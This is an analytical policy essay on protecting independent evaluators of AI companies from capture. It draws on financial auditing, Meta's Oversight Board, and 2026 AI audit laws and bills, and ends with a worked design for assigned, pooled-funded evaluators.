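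In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) examined the annual reports of 1,528 American companies. Fewer than 30% had an auditor in 1900, and about 80% had one in 1933, just before the federal government began to require annual audits. The requirement raised that share by at most 8 percentage points. Companies also tended to choose auditors who had many clients and relied little on any one of them, which DeAngelo's theory treats as a sign of independence. If anything, this preference was stronger before the law than after it.

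Some of those audits were less voluntary than they look, because the New York Stock Exchange had since April 1932 asked companies seeking a listing to commit to annual audits. But the share of companies with auditors had been rising for three decades by then. The companies that never hired an auditor were larger and more profitable than the others, and their shares traded less. They probably had less need of new investors, and so of an auditor to vouch for them.

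Britain later did nearly the reverse when it stopped requiring some small private companies to have audits. In *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, Lennox and Pittman (2011) found that companies that kept their audits received better credit ratings, although the audits gave the same assurance as before. Companies that dropped their audits received worse ratings. In an article for ISCA, Singapore's professional body for accountants, Lennox explains that a lender may trust a company more because it chose an audit, and that requiring audits of every company hides which ones would have chosen them.

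Stahl and Strausz (2017) defend letting sellers pay for certification on the grounds that, if choosing to be reviewed is informative, refusing is too. When sellers pay, buyers can infer that a seller without a certificate has something to hide, an inference they can't make when buyers pay. On this argument, an AI company that pays for its own evaluation at least makes companies that don't look as if they have something to hide.

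Readers of AI evaluations can't so easily infer that a developer who refuses access has something to hide, because the developer may have an innocent reason, such as protecting a trade secret. Buck, who writes on the forum LessWrong and works with Redwood Research, describes the dilemma this creates for anyone who rates developers. A rater who marks a company down for secrecy gives it a reason to open up, but the company can then tell its staff that the rater has no idea what is going on. When the website AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating, largely because Google had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind said they found the site less credible. A rater who makes a best guess instead avoids this problem, but gives a company that is doing surprisingly badly a reason to keep quiet.

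Financial audits also have an advantage that AI evaluations lack. The investors who read a company's accounts lose money if the accounts are false, so managers who need their money have to satisfy them. An AI company's customers want a model that works and doesn't leak their data. If the model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims may have no dealings with the company. The company could therefore have a commercial reason to want a strict verdict on reliability and a vague one on catastrophic risk.

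Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute in January 2026 to promote AI audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he expects business customers, insurers and investors to demand them. Insurers look like the most promising of these for safety, because an insurer that covers third-party claims against an AI developer would care about the risks an audit finds much as the victims would. But it would care only up to the limit of the policy, and the worst accidents could cost far more than any insurer would cover.

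### What a pass can leave out

An honest reviewer may still tell the public very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a certifier that can see a product's quality, charges the seller and decides in advance how much to reveal to buyers. A certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether the product meets some minimal standard.

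Suppose that products are worth anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely, and that buyers assume an uncertified product is worthless. If a certifier publishes exact values, sellers will pay no more than their product is worth. Its best fee is then $50, which attracts only the better half of sellers and brings in $25 averaged over all sellers. If it instead gives everyone the same certificate, every seller can charge the average value of $50, so the certifier can collect nearly $50 from each of them, about twice as much, while revealing nothing about quality. A minimal standard becomes worthwhile when some products are harmful, because the certifier then has to exclude those to keep buyers interested.

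Some labels on ordinary goods show only whether a product met a standard. *Coarse Grades* notes that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, issues pass-or-fail labels and typically keeps the exact results confidential. The American government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while its compulsory label gives the exact energy use. In AI, Anthropic said publicly that its research had not yet sped up by a factor of two, but METR pointed out that this statement concealed a private estimate just below two.

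Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In New York, though, garages with more rivals passed more cars. The two findings are compatible because Lizzeri's certifiers compete to inform buyers who understand what each certificate means, while a driver with a smoky engine only wants to satisfy the state. More evaluators would help in AI if the people reading the reports knew which evaluators were strict. Otherwise, adding evaluators could make oversight worse.

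### Who can rewrite the arrangement

Congress cannot abolish the president's veto without a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must ratify. An AI company's managers can usually change its policy on outside evaluators whenever they like.

*The Enlightened Absolutists (2026)*, an essay by a political economist who has helped Meta design oversight of its content decisions, makes a similar complaint about the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic also interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it, so nobody could stop the company from abandoning it. The essay compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who held liberal views for his time but left no institution that would bind his successors.

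This difference makes dependence more dangerous at a company, but also easier to fix. A company is already subject to courts and legislatures, whereas Madison had to design a check on the most powerful body in the country. A reviewer with a long contract can sue if the company breaks it, and two attorneys general can enforce the conditions they attached to OpenAI's restructuring. Lawmakers could protect evaluators in a similar way, but the main American commitment so far, the White House accord, is voluntary.

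An AI company can also ask several evaluators to review a model and publicise the most favourable review, whereas Congress has to send its bills to whoever is president. Suppose a company sends an unsafe model to five strict reviewers, each with a 10% chance of passing it by mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the public hears about that pass but not the other four reviews, it will still be 97% confident that the model is safe.

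Madison's opponent Caleb Strong relied on elections to replace legislators whom an executive had offended. AI companies hold no such elections. Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019 apart from five days, and Anthropic's founders will hold just over half the voting power on most matters after its shares go on sale. An evaluator who embarrasses either company will probably face the same people when her contract ends. Long-serving leaders can at least keep a promise for many years, but their successors may not feel obliged to honour it.

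### Rivals, and people without a vote

Legislatures seldom lose business to one another, though Delaware loosened its company law after Tesla and others left. AI companies compete constantly. If one of them delays a model to satisfy a reviewer and its rivals don't, it loses customers and perhaps investors. *The Enlightened Absolutists* suggests that a company could promise to let outside reviewers halt its releases, provided its main rivals do the same, as countries do in arms control. That would remove much of the disadvantage of going first, but a company could also use its rivals as an excuse never to start.

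Competition can also make a company want a reviewer. Nossel, in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, observes that Anthropic presents safety as what sets it apart from competitors. A company that sells itself on safety loses more than others if people stop believing its claims. But Nossel doubts that reputation alone will hold a company to its promises, since social media companies also began with high-minded talk.

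Competition makes openness harder for an AI developer than for a legislature. The president and the public can read the whole text of a bill, but a developer's most important methods are valuable because competitors don't know them. Buck adds that a developer has more reason to withhold private information from an assessor whose reports make it easy to compare companies. He notes that METR deliberately made such comparisons very hard in its report on four developers. METR may have had to do this to get all four to take part, but it leaves customers unable to reward the safest company.

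Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson trusted a legislature more when its members had the same interests as their constituents. The people an AI model might harm are not the company's constituents, since they can't vote out its directors and most of them don't hold its shares. This difference is one of degree, because American legislatures in 1787 were also far from representing everyone their laws affected. Injured people can still sue, and Nossel mentions a growing number of lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. But a lawsuit makes a company pay only after the harm is done, which is little help if the company can't afford the damages.

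### A reviewer who can only publish

Sherman called an executive independent of the legislature the essence of tyranny, and Mason saw McClurg's proposal of tenure during good behaviour as a step towards monarchy. Both had reason to worry about giving job security to someone who would command an army. Evaluators have no such power. Even if METR's staff had posts for life at Anthropic, they could not block a model's release or take over the company, so their independence is much safer to grant.

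Letting evaluators publish freely is not entirely safe. Congress can override a bad veto, but nobody can unpublish a trade secret or the details of a dangerous biological experiment. A careless report could also cost a company a great deal of money before it had time to respond. These risks justify narrow redactions, but are much weaker reasons for letting a company choose the evaluator or decide when she must leave. Companies' concessions in 2026 roughly match this reasoning, since they have given some evaluators wide freedom to publish but have given none the right to stop a release.

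The same lack of power makes an evaluator's independence less useful. Her report works only if it persuades someone who can act, whereas a president's veto takes effect even if nobody reads his reasons. The president can also bargain because the legislature needs his signature, but an evaluator can offer only her approval, which a company can often do without. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because a regulator acted on the worst readings.

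*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes a more powerful reviewer for Anthropic, an external board of five to seven members that could delay any release by 90 days for an independent review. A formal petition by employees could also trigger the delay. Such a board would be much more like Madison's executive and would face a more similar danger, because the more a reviewer can harm a company, the more the company gains by controlling the reviewer's appointment. METR may be free to criticise Anthropic partly because its criticism has done the company little harm so far.

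### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tried a version of this before the AI companies did. Its Oversight Board hears appeals about what people may post, and Meta has to follow the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites the Board as an example of an enforcer that a company doesn't control.

On paper, members of Meta's Oversight Board are better protected than any AI evaluator. Under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), they serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. Nobody can remove members or withhold their pay because of their decisions. The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) make renewal automatic for members who have carried out their duties. Meta helped choose the first members, then left selection to the Board. It funds the Board through a trust and can't take back money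 it has given.

Meta kept three powers. It appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the members. It can decline a request for information that it thinks the Board doesn't reasonably need. It also reads the trust's annual reports and decides how much more money to provide. So although members don't need Meta's goodwill to get another term, the Board as a whole depends on it for further funding.

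Meta also writes the rules that the Board applies. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with notes written by users, and it loosened its rules on hate speech. In *Oversight Board to Engage with Meta on its Fact-Checking Replacement*, the Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, McConnell and colleagues) welcomed the change to fact-checking and added that they would review the other changes. Michael McConnell soon admitted that the Board had not known about the new hate-speech rules. Speaking for himself, he said the timing looked like "buckling to political pressure" (Hetzner, 2025, *Meta's oversight board blindsided by Mark Zuckerberg's decision*).

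The Oversight Board's first decisions after the announcement came in April, in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. The Board ruled on eleven cases, ordered Meta to take down five posts it had left up, and criticised the company for announcing the changes "hastily". It also made 17 recommendations, including one to assess how the new rules would affect human rights. The new rules hadn't changed the outcome of any of the eleven cases.

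Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board, like Meta, was becoming more tolerant of harmful speech. The Board may have been deferring to Meta. But it exists to protect free expression, so its members may have held such views all along, and a handful of decisions isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Meta's funding of the Oversight Board is a clearer sign of dependence. In 2022 Meta promised the Board $150m over three years, and in 2024 it promised at least $30m a year for the next three. In April 2026 Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the funding significantly, had signalled further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also sending the Board fewer cases. In May Meta agreed to add $13m to keep the Board running through 2028, according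 to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. The $13m adds to whatever the trust still held, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier sums.

Platformer's sources mentioned tight budgets and shifting priorities rather than punishment, at a time when Meta was automating more of its moderation and spending heavily on AI. A reviewer can lose her funding because the company has stopped caring about her work, even if nobody there resents it. Zuckerberg created the Board when Meta faced mounting criticism at home and a credible verdict was worth paying for. By January 2025 he was calling Trump's election a "cultural tipping point", and the critics he seemed most anxious to satisfy thought Meta removed too much content. AI companies promised evaluators more access in the months after the Hugging Face attack, but the companies' interest in a credible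 verdict could fade in the same way.

The cuts don't seem to have stopped the Board from criticising Meta. When it announced the extra $13m, its co-chair Paolo Carozza praised Meta's leadership in supporting independent scrutiny, which did not help the Board look independent. Five months later, the co-chairs criticised Meta for removing a "No Kings" protest account before the American midterm elections and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. The Oversight Board (2026) also complained that Meta still published no measures of how well it protects elections, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election.

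The members' job security probably explains some of that candour. The Board's influence is harder to judge. It made more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025, and Meta carried out about 75% of them, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That is a good record for advice Meta can ignore, and it shows that a reviewer who can only publish still has some power. But the figure counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change Meta would rather not make. In 2022 Meta withdrew a request for the Board's advice on posts about the war in Ukraine. Meta also made the January 2025 changes, which mattered more than most of the 300 recommendations, without first taking them to the Board.

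Nossel, who sits on the Board, calls its powers "sharply limited" but thinks Anthropic's users need something like it. Platformer reported that the trust might create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. Working for several companies would make its reviewers less dependent on any one of them, but those companies would have to want this kind of review, which Meta had grown tired of paying for.

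## Which rules on appointment, tenure, pay and publication protect a reviewer?

Meta can't remove a member of its Oversight Board over a decision, but it can let the Board's funding run out. A company that loses one kind of control over its reviewer still has the others, so judging a protective rule means asking what a company that dislikes the review would try next.

### Who appoints the reviewer

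Letting managers choose the reviewer costs nothing, but it is the weakest arrangement because they can approach several candidates and hire the most agreeable. American public companies must instead leave the choice to independent directors. This adds little expense, but the chief executive may have helped choose those directors.

A stricter rule makes the company choose from a list of licensed reviewers. Examining the applicants takes money and expertise. California's Government Operations Agency expected an early plan just to register AI auditors to cost $5m to $10m a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Licensing keeps out incompetent reviewers, but the company can still choose the most lenient of the licensed ones.

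A regulator can also choose the reviewer itself. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert. Kalkar and colleagues note that it can appoint the expert or let the firm do so, and that the firm pays either way. When the regulator chooses, the company will lobby it or object to one candidate after another until a friendly one comes up. Kalkar and colleagues would accept an objection only if the company could document that the candidate had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification.

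If reviewers are chosen by lot, the company has nobody to lobby when the choice is made. But the lot may fall on someone unsuitable, as Gerry pointed out to Wilson in 1787. The company could also try to influence who enters the draw, for example by pressing for a security requirement that only its business partners can meet. So a lottery still needs a licensing body that the company doesn't control.

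### Term and removal

A reviewer has the least protection if the company can end her contract at any time. A fixed contract helps until it nears its end, which for some of OpenAI's evaluators is only weeks away. A longer renewable term only delays the pressure to secure renewal, which a single non-renewable term removes. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights favoured their own governments less once they could no longer seek re-election.

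The drawback is that each new reviewer has to learn the organisation from scratch. A company can get round the rule by offering a departing reviewer other work, such as a consulting contract. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore ban evaluators from selling advice or help with fixing problems to the companies they evaluate.

A fixed term does little to protect a reviewer if the company can end it early. A rule that required only notice and reasons did not keep American inspectors general in office. Listed grounds for removal offer more protection, especially if an outside body applies them and the reviewer keeps her access until it has decided. Broadly worded grounds can still be misused. Under the California law described in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's procedures for ending an evaluator's official designation must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" and conduct that casts doubt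 on its integrity or competence. Both grounds are sensible, but a company annoyed by a report could file complaints under either.

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that would require the largest AI developers to hire federally licensed private evaluators. The government would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if new technology had made its methods obsolete. AI changes so quickly that a developer could claim this about almost any method after a year.

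Another of the bill's grounds for revoking a licence is better targeted. An evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives evaluators a strong reason to report problems, but also a reason to warn about everything. Korean companies saw the same excess of caution in their assigned auditors.

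### Who pays

The AI audit laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 let a company pay its reviewer as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A company can easily comply and still influence the reviewer, who hopes to earn next year's fee too.

Donations remove that hope, and METR relies on them. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small to support a field of evaluators. Government funding could be larger, but taxpayers would then pay to check private companies, and politicians could cut the budget. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Separate committees oversee and review its research so that its sponsors don't judge the work.

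Under pooled funding, many companies pay into a fund that a third party spends. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10m to $50m by their estimate. They compare this amount with the average audit fee of a large American company. They would like the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund and an independent non-profit to run it.

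A voluntary fund is weak because few companies would pay into it. If three developers had capital spending of $100bn, $60bn and $20bn a year and contributed 0.05% of it, they would pay $50m, $30m and $10m. The fund would lose 56% of its income if the largest withdrew, so the evaluators would depend on that developer almost as much as if it had hired them. A developer could also reduce its contribution by renting computers instead of buying them, because rent is not capital spending.

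Kalkar and colleagues address the first problem by making contributions compulsory and payable in advance, like the fees that finance the PCAOB. They address the second by basing each fee on the expected work, which depends on factors such as the number of model families and how often they change. A company that can't leave will still try to shrink the fund's budget, so Kalkar and colleagues want a publicly accountable body to approve it. The SEC does this for the PCAOB, and its example shows that the approving body can itself cut the budget.

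The fund also has to decide what to pay evaluators for. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying them for reaching agreed stages and for following a plan they filed in advance, but not paying more for finding more failures. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings matched a second set of readings. Paying for matching results would be harder in AI, where two competent evaluators may disagree because there is no settled way to measure.

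### A right to information

An evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", in a phrase Kalkar and colleagues quote. The Illinois General Assembly's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read on its premises. These precautions are reasonable for a model's most sensitive details, but a developer that applied them to every document could greatly slow an audit.

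The FRONTIER bill would narrow that loophole. It would require a developer's security rules for its licensed evaluator to be proportionate to the secrets they protect, and the evaluator's report to describe any material limit on access. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk work and requiring the developer to explain each refusal.

Someone must also be able to enforce a reviewer's right to information. Michigan's state auditor asked the state's unemployment agency for data on an algorithm it used. The agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer such requests, and failed to supply credible, complete and timely data. Kalkar and colleagues, who cite the case, want an arbitrator to make binding decisions in disputes over access. They would also let an evaluator conclude that there was too little evidence to judge,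 so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

A developer that set out to deceive could still mislead a reviewer protected by these rules. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

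### What the public and the regulator read

A company may have the right to veto a reviewer's whole report, to remove anything non-public, or to remove only narrow kinds of information fixed in advance. Anthropic has only the last of these rights over what METR's embedded staff publish. Reviewers would be better protected if an outsider could read the removed passages and restore them.

In Illinois, the auditor gives her report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a summary. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, and must describe what it removed and why. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so the law gives officials no routine way to check its explanations. The developer also produces the summary, which is all that most people will read.

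Under the FRONTIER bill, the licensed evaluator would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. If a federal or participating state official thought a redaction too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. But more people would hold the developer's secrets, and government files can leak too.

The proposals differ on how much the public should see. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least every quarter, with the evidence behind each finding. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full findings to the developer and an oversight body, and give the public a standard statement of what the evaluator examined, the result and its limits. Their proposal protects secrets better, but it is open to Cotra's objection that a verdict alone means little without settled standards, so Charnock and colleagues' proposal is the better default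 for now.

### Later jobs

An early version of a California bill on AI auditors would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the successive versions. The one that became law forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their part in it ends. The law keeps a general ban on auditing a company with which they have ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

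Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period between working for a developer and reviewing one, in either order. These periods shrink the pool of reviewers, because developers often want to hire the people who can evaluate the most capable models. A company can also wait out a one-year ban or hire the reviewer through a subsidiary.

Charnock and colleagues mention waiting periods for a different purpose, to stop evaluators from taking one developer's secrets to another. The two purposes can conflict, because a contract that bars an evaluator from joining the host's rivals but not the host makes her more dependent on the company she is checking.

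### Where a serious concern goes

Under the Illinois law's audit rules, an auditor with concerns writes a report for the developer and has no duty to warn anyone else. The FRONTIER bill would require a licensed evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one.

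If calling a danger "imminent" could shut down a product, an evaluator's report has real consequences, but evaluators may also hesitate to use the word. When the product is worth billions, an evaluator might call the danger "serious" instead. Intermediate steps, such as a warning to the company's board, would help. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel for reporting a company's interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

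### What the current rules require

Five sets of rules now cover outside AI evaluation in some form, and one important bill is pending.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to companies that signed it | The company arranges the evaluation | The core requirement doesn't mention payment |
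| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | The developer "shall annually retain a third party" | The developer "may compensate" the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by 2028 | Any company that wants an assessment | The evaluator "may accept payment from a party being assessed" |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; registration compulsory from 2029 | The company that buys the audit | The company that buys the audit |
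| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Not among its minimum conditions | Not among its minimum conditions |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | The developer, from licensed evaluators if it is very large | The developer |

The EU's code, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, obliges companies to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Adan and colleagues say it covers an evaluator's access, computing power, time, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. These all matter, but they concern an evaluator who has already been appointed.

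Of the four American instruments, only Illinois's SB 315 requires anyone to undergo an audit, and no other state has such a requirement, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but its definitions don't cover that term. Accenture earns money by helping clients use Claude, and a court might have to decide whether that gives it a financial interest in Anthropic.

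The Illinois auditor's job is also limited to checking whether the developer has complied with the law, including the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. The FRONTIER bill would require a similar audit, but the licensed evaluators of very large developers would also judge whether the framework was good enough. That requires more judgement, so it matters more who chooses the evaluator, and the bill lets the developer choose.

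California's SB 813 does not require companies to hire a reviewer, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework. The state must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which brings in expertise but also gives the industry a say over who can review it. An audit that follows the state's standards will count as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved evaluators and also gives companies that pass some help in civil cases. These legal benefits encourage companies to volunteer but also give them more reason to choose a lenient evaluator.

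The FRONTIER bill had not left committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before early January 2027. It would protect licensed evaluators from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since the damages could exceed everything they own. But fear of damages also helps deter auditors from staying silent, so the bill relies heavily on the threat of losing the licence.

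### Four proposals

Brundage and colleagues propose the smallest change to who hires auditors. They want companies and auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard contract terms that would stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors but don't choose one in their main recommendations.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what evaluators can do once they are inside a company. They want continuous assessment, because a short visit can't track systems that change every week. Their main recommendations don't cover who chooses and pays the evaluators, so a developer could adopt nearly all of them and still decide each year whether to invite the same evaluators back.

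Koivula and Tlaie, and Kalkar and colleagues, would stop companies from choosing and paying their own assessors. In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, a fund selects and pays assessors, and rotates any who work with a single company. In Kalkar and colleagues' plan, evaluators would bid for work by submitting plans. A committee with fixed terms would compare costs only among the plans that met its technical standards, which should discourage unrealistically low bids. An oversight body would recheck some evaluations at random, along with the most important ones and any that attract credible complaints.

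The plans complement each other fairly well. An evaluator assigned by a fund still needs the access that Charnock and colleagues describe, and an evaluator with that access is safer if the developer can't replace her. The plans differ mainly in how much they depend on lawmakers. Companies could sign Charnock and colleagues' terms now, while Kalkar and colleagues admit that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet.

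### Objections

Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff. They also cite a warning that the two groups share social networks and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture". Choosing reviewers by lottery removes the company's hold over them but not their shared outlook, just as a lottery among state bank examiners would not change a shared worry about local jobs. Training more people and hiring from other fields, such as security or medicine, would help, but both are slow, which is a reason to start with a few developers.

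Rotation also loses the knowledge that evaluators have built up. Replacing a third of them each year would reduce this loss, because the team would always include people with one and two years' experience. If each third came from a different firm, the scheme would need a new firm every year, which a small field can't supply. A handover period is easier to arrange, but the departing team may pass on its sympathy for the company along with its knowledge.

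Companies worry most about trade secrets, and rotating evaluators exposes those secrets to more people. If a team of ten is replaced every three years, 30 outsiders rather than ten will have seen them after nine years. Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on evaluators, controlled rooms for reading sensitive material, and loss of official status for anyone who mishandles it. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on the company's premises is safer than sending material out. These measures reduce the risk but can't remove it.

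The hardest objection is that the body in charge of the reviewers may be captured too. Under the FRONTIER bill, a single official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce would license evaluators and could revoke their licences, so a government that wanted gentle reviews would need to replace only that person. The title of a LessWrong essay, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, suggests another worry, that the office might be too weak to do the job.

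The bill's supporters at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reply that private evaluators bring expertise and capacity, and that government would have to intervene only in an emergency. That lowers the demands on the regulator, but a weak regulator could still license weak evaluators. One good safeguard is that the Comptroller General, who has unusually strong job security, would report every year on the evaluators' independence.

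The bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers, and Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the clause's targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the reports and sue over violations. But the bank examiners showed the value of a second institution with different priorities, and letting only the federal government set audit rules would lose some of that value.

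### A design for one developer and three evaluators

Suppose a law covers one developer, which spends $30bn a year on AI equipment. A licensing board has approved three evaluators, Alder, Birch and Cedar, after checking that none of them does other business with the developer.

The board draws lots in public and selects Birch. Birch's team of ten gets one three-year term, with the last three months set aside for a handover, and Birch can't serve this developer again. The next draw is between Alder and Cedar. Only one evaluator would be left for the third term, and the developer would know in advance which one it was getting, so the board has six years to license more.

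At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05%, the developer pays $15m a year in advance into a pool. Birch gets a flat $11m from the pool, whatever it finds. Another $2m goes to back-checks, $1m to administration and $1m to a reserve for urgent investigations. The reserve also covers part of the salaries of departing staff, who can't work for the developer for a year.

Birch reaches 40 formal conclusions a year, such as "the monitoring system catches most attempts to evade it". The fund picks 20% of them at random, the same share as in Gujarat, and has somebody else repeat the work. Suppose a back-check notices a softened conclusion 70% of the time. Then:

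chance that one softened conclusion comes to light = 0.20 × 0.70 = 14%

chance that at least one of twelve comes to light = 1 − 0.86¹² = 84%

If Birch softened one conclusion every quarter for three years, the checks would probably expose it, but they would usually miss a single lapse. The fund should therefore also recheck every conclusion that a serious danger is under control, which raises the chance of catching a lapse in those conclusions to 70%. Even the 14% chance of catching a single lapse may be enough to deter a calculating evaluator, because Birch loses nothing by reporting honestly. It took a 29% chance of exposure to deter the auditor in the earlier example, because she could lose a client by reporting honestly.

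The fund would do better to give the back-checks to a university or a government laboratory than to Alder or Cedar. Birch might later check Alder's and Cedar's work, so each of the three could go easy on the others in the hope of the same treatment. Kalkar and colleagues also suggest testing evaluators with simulated cases hidden in their ordinary work. If the fund planted ten flaws and Birch found six, the public would have an estimate of the share of problems an insider finds, which METR's first pilot couldn't provide.

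Birch sends each quarterly report to the developer and the regulator at the same time. The developer has two weeks to correct factual mistakes and mark trade secrets, and a referee who has read the full text can restore anything the developer removed without good reason. Only the licensing board can dismiss Birch, after a hearing, and Birch keeps its access until the board rules. If the board dismisses Birch, it draws again for a replacement, so the developer can't know in advance who that would be.

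A determined developer could still weaken the review by answering requests slowly, lobbying for a smaller contribution, or being so friendly to ten people for three years that they stopped looking hard. The back-checks are the main defence against that friendliness. The developer could also buy Cedar, as OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire. That would shrink the draw, so the law would need to cover such purchases.

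### If only one rule is possible

Someone other than the developer should assign the evaluator for a fixed period, and the developer should have to admit her. Evidence from other fields suggests that this rule protects a reviewer more than any of the alternatives would alone.

Separate funding alone does not seem to be enough. METR has it, but worry about future access still affected its report on the Hugging Face attack. Korea assigned auditors to companies but left the companies to pay them, and there are some signs that accounts improved. A term limit alone also looks weak, since auditors in Gujarat hid most breaches despite having one.

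A rule requiring evaluators to send the full report to a regulator and the developer at the same time would be cheaper and could start sooner. It would prevent a developer from burying a finding, but not from choosing an evaluator unlikely to make adverse findings. It also would not prevent an evaluator from softening a finding before sending the report.

Assignment alone could still fail if evaluators earned too little to do the work properly, as the researchers in Gujarat warned. But AI evaluators have described a different weakness in their own work, the worry that developers will stop inviting them, and assigned evaluators don't need an invitation.
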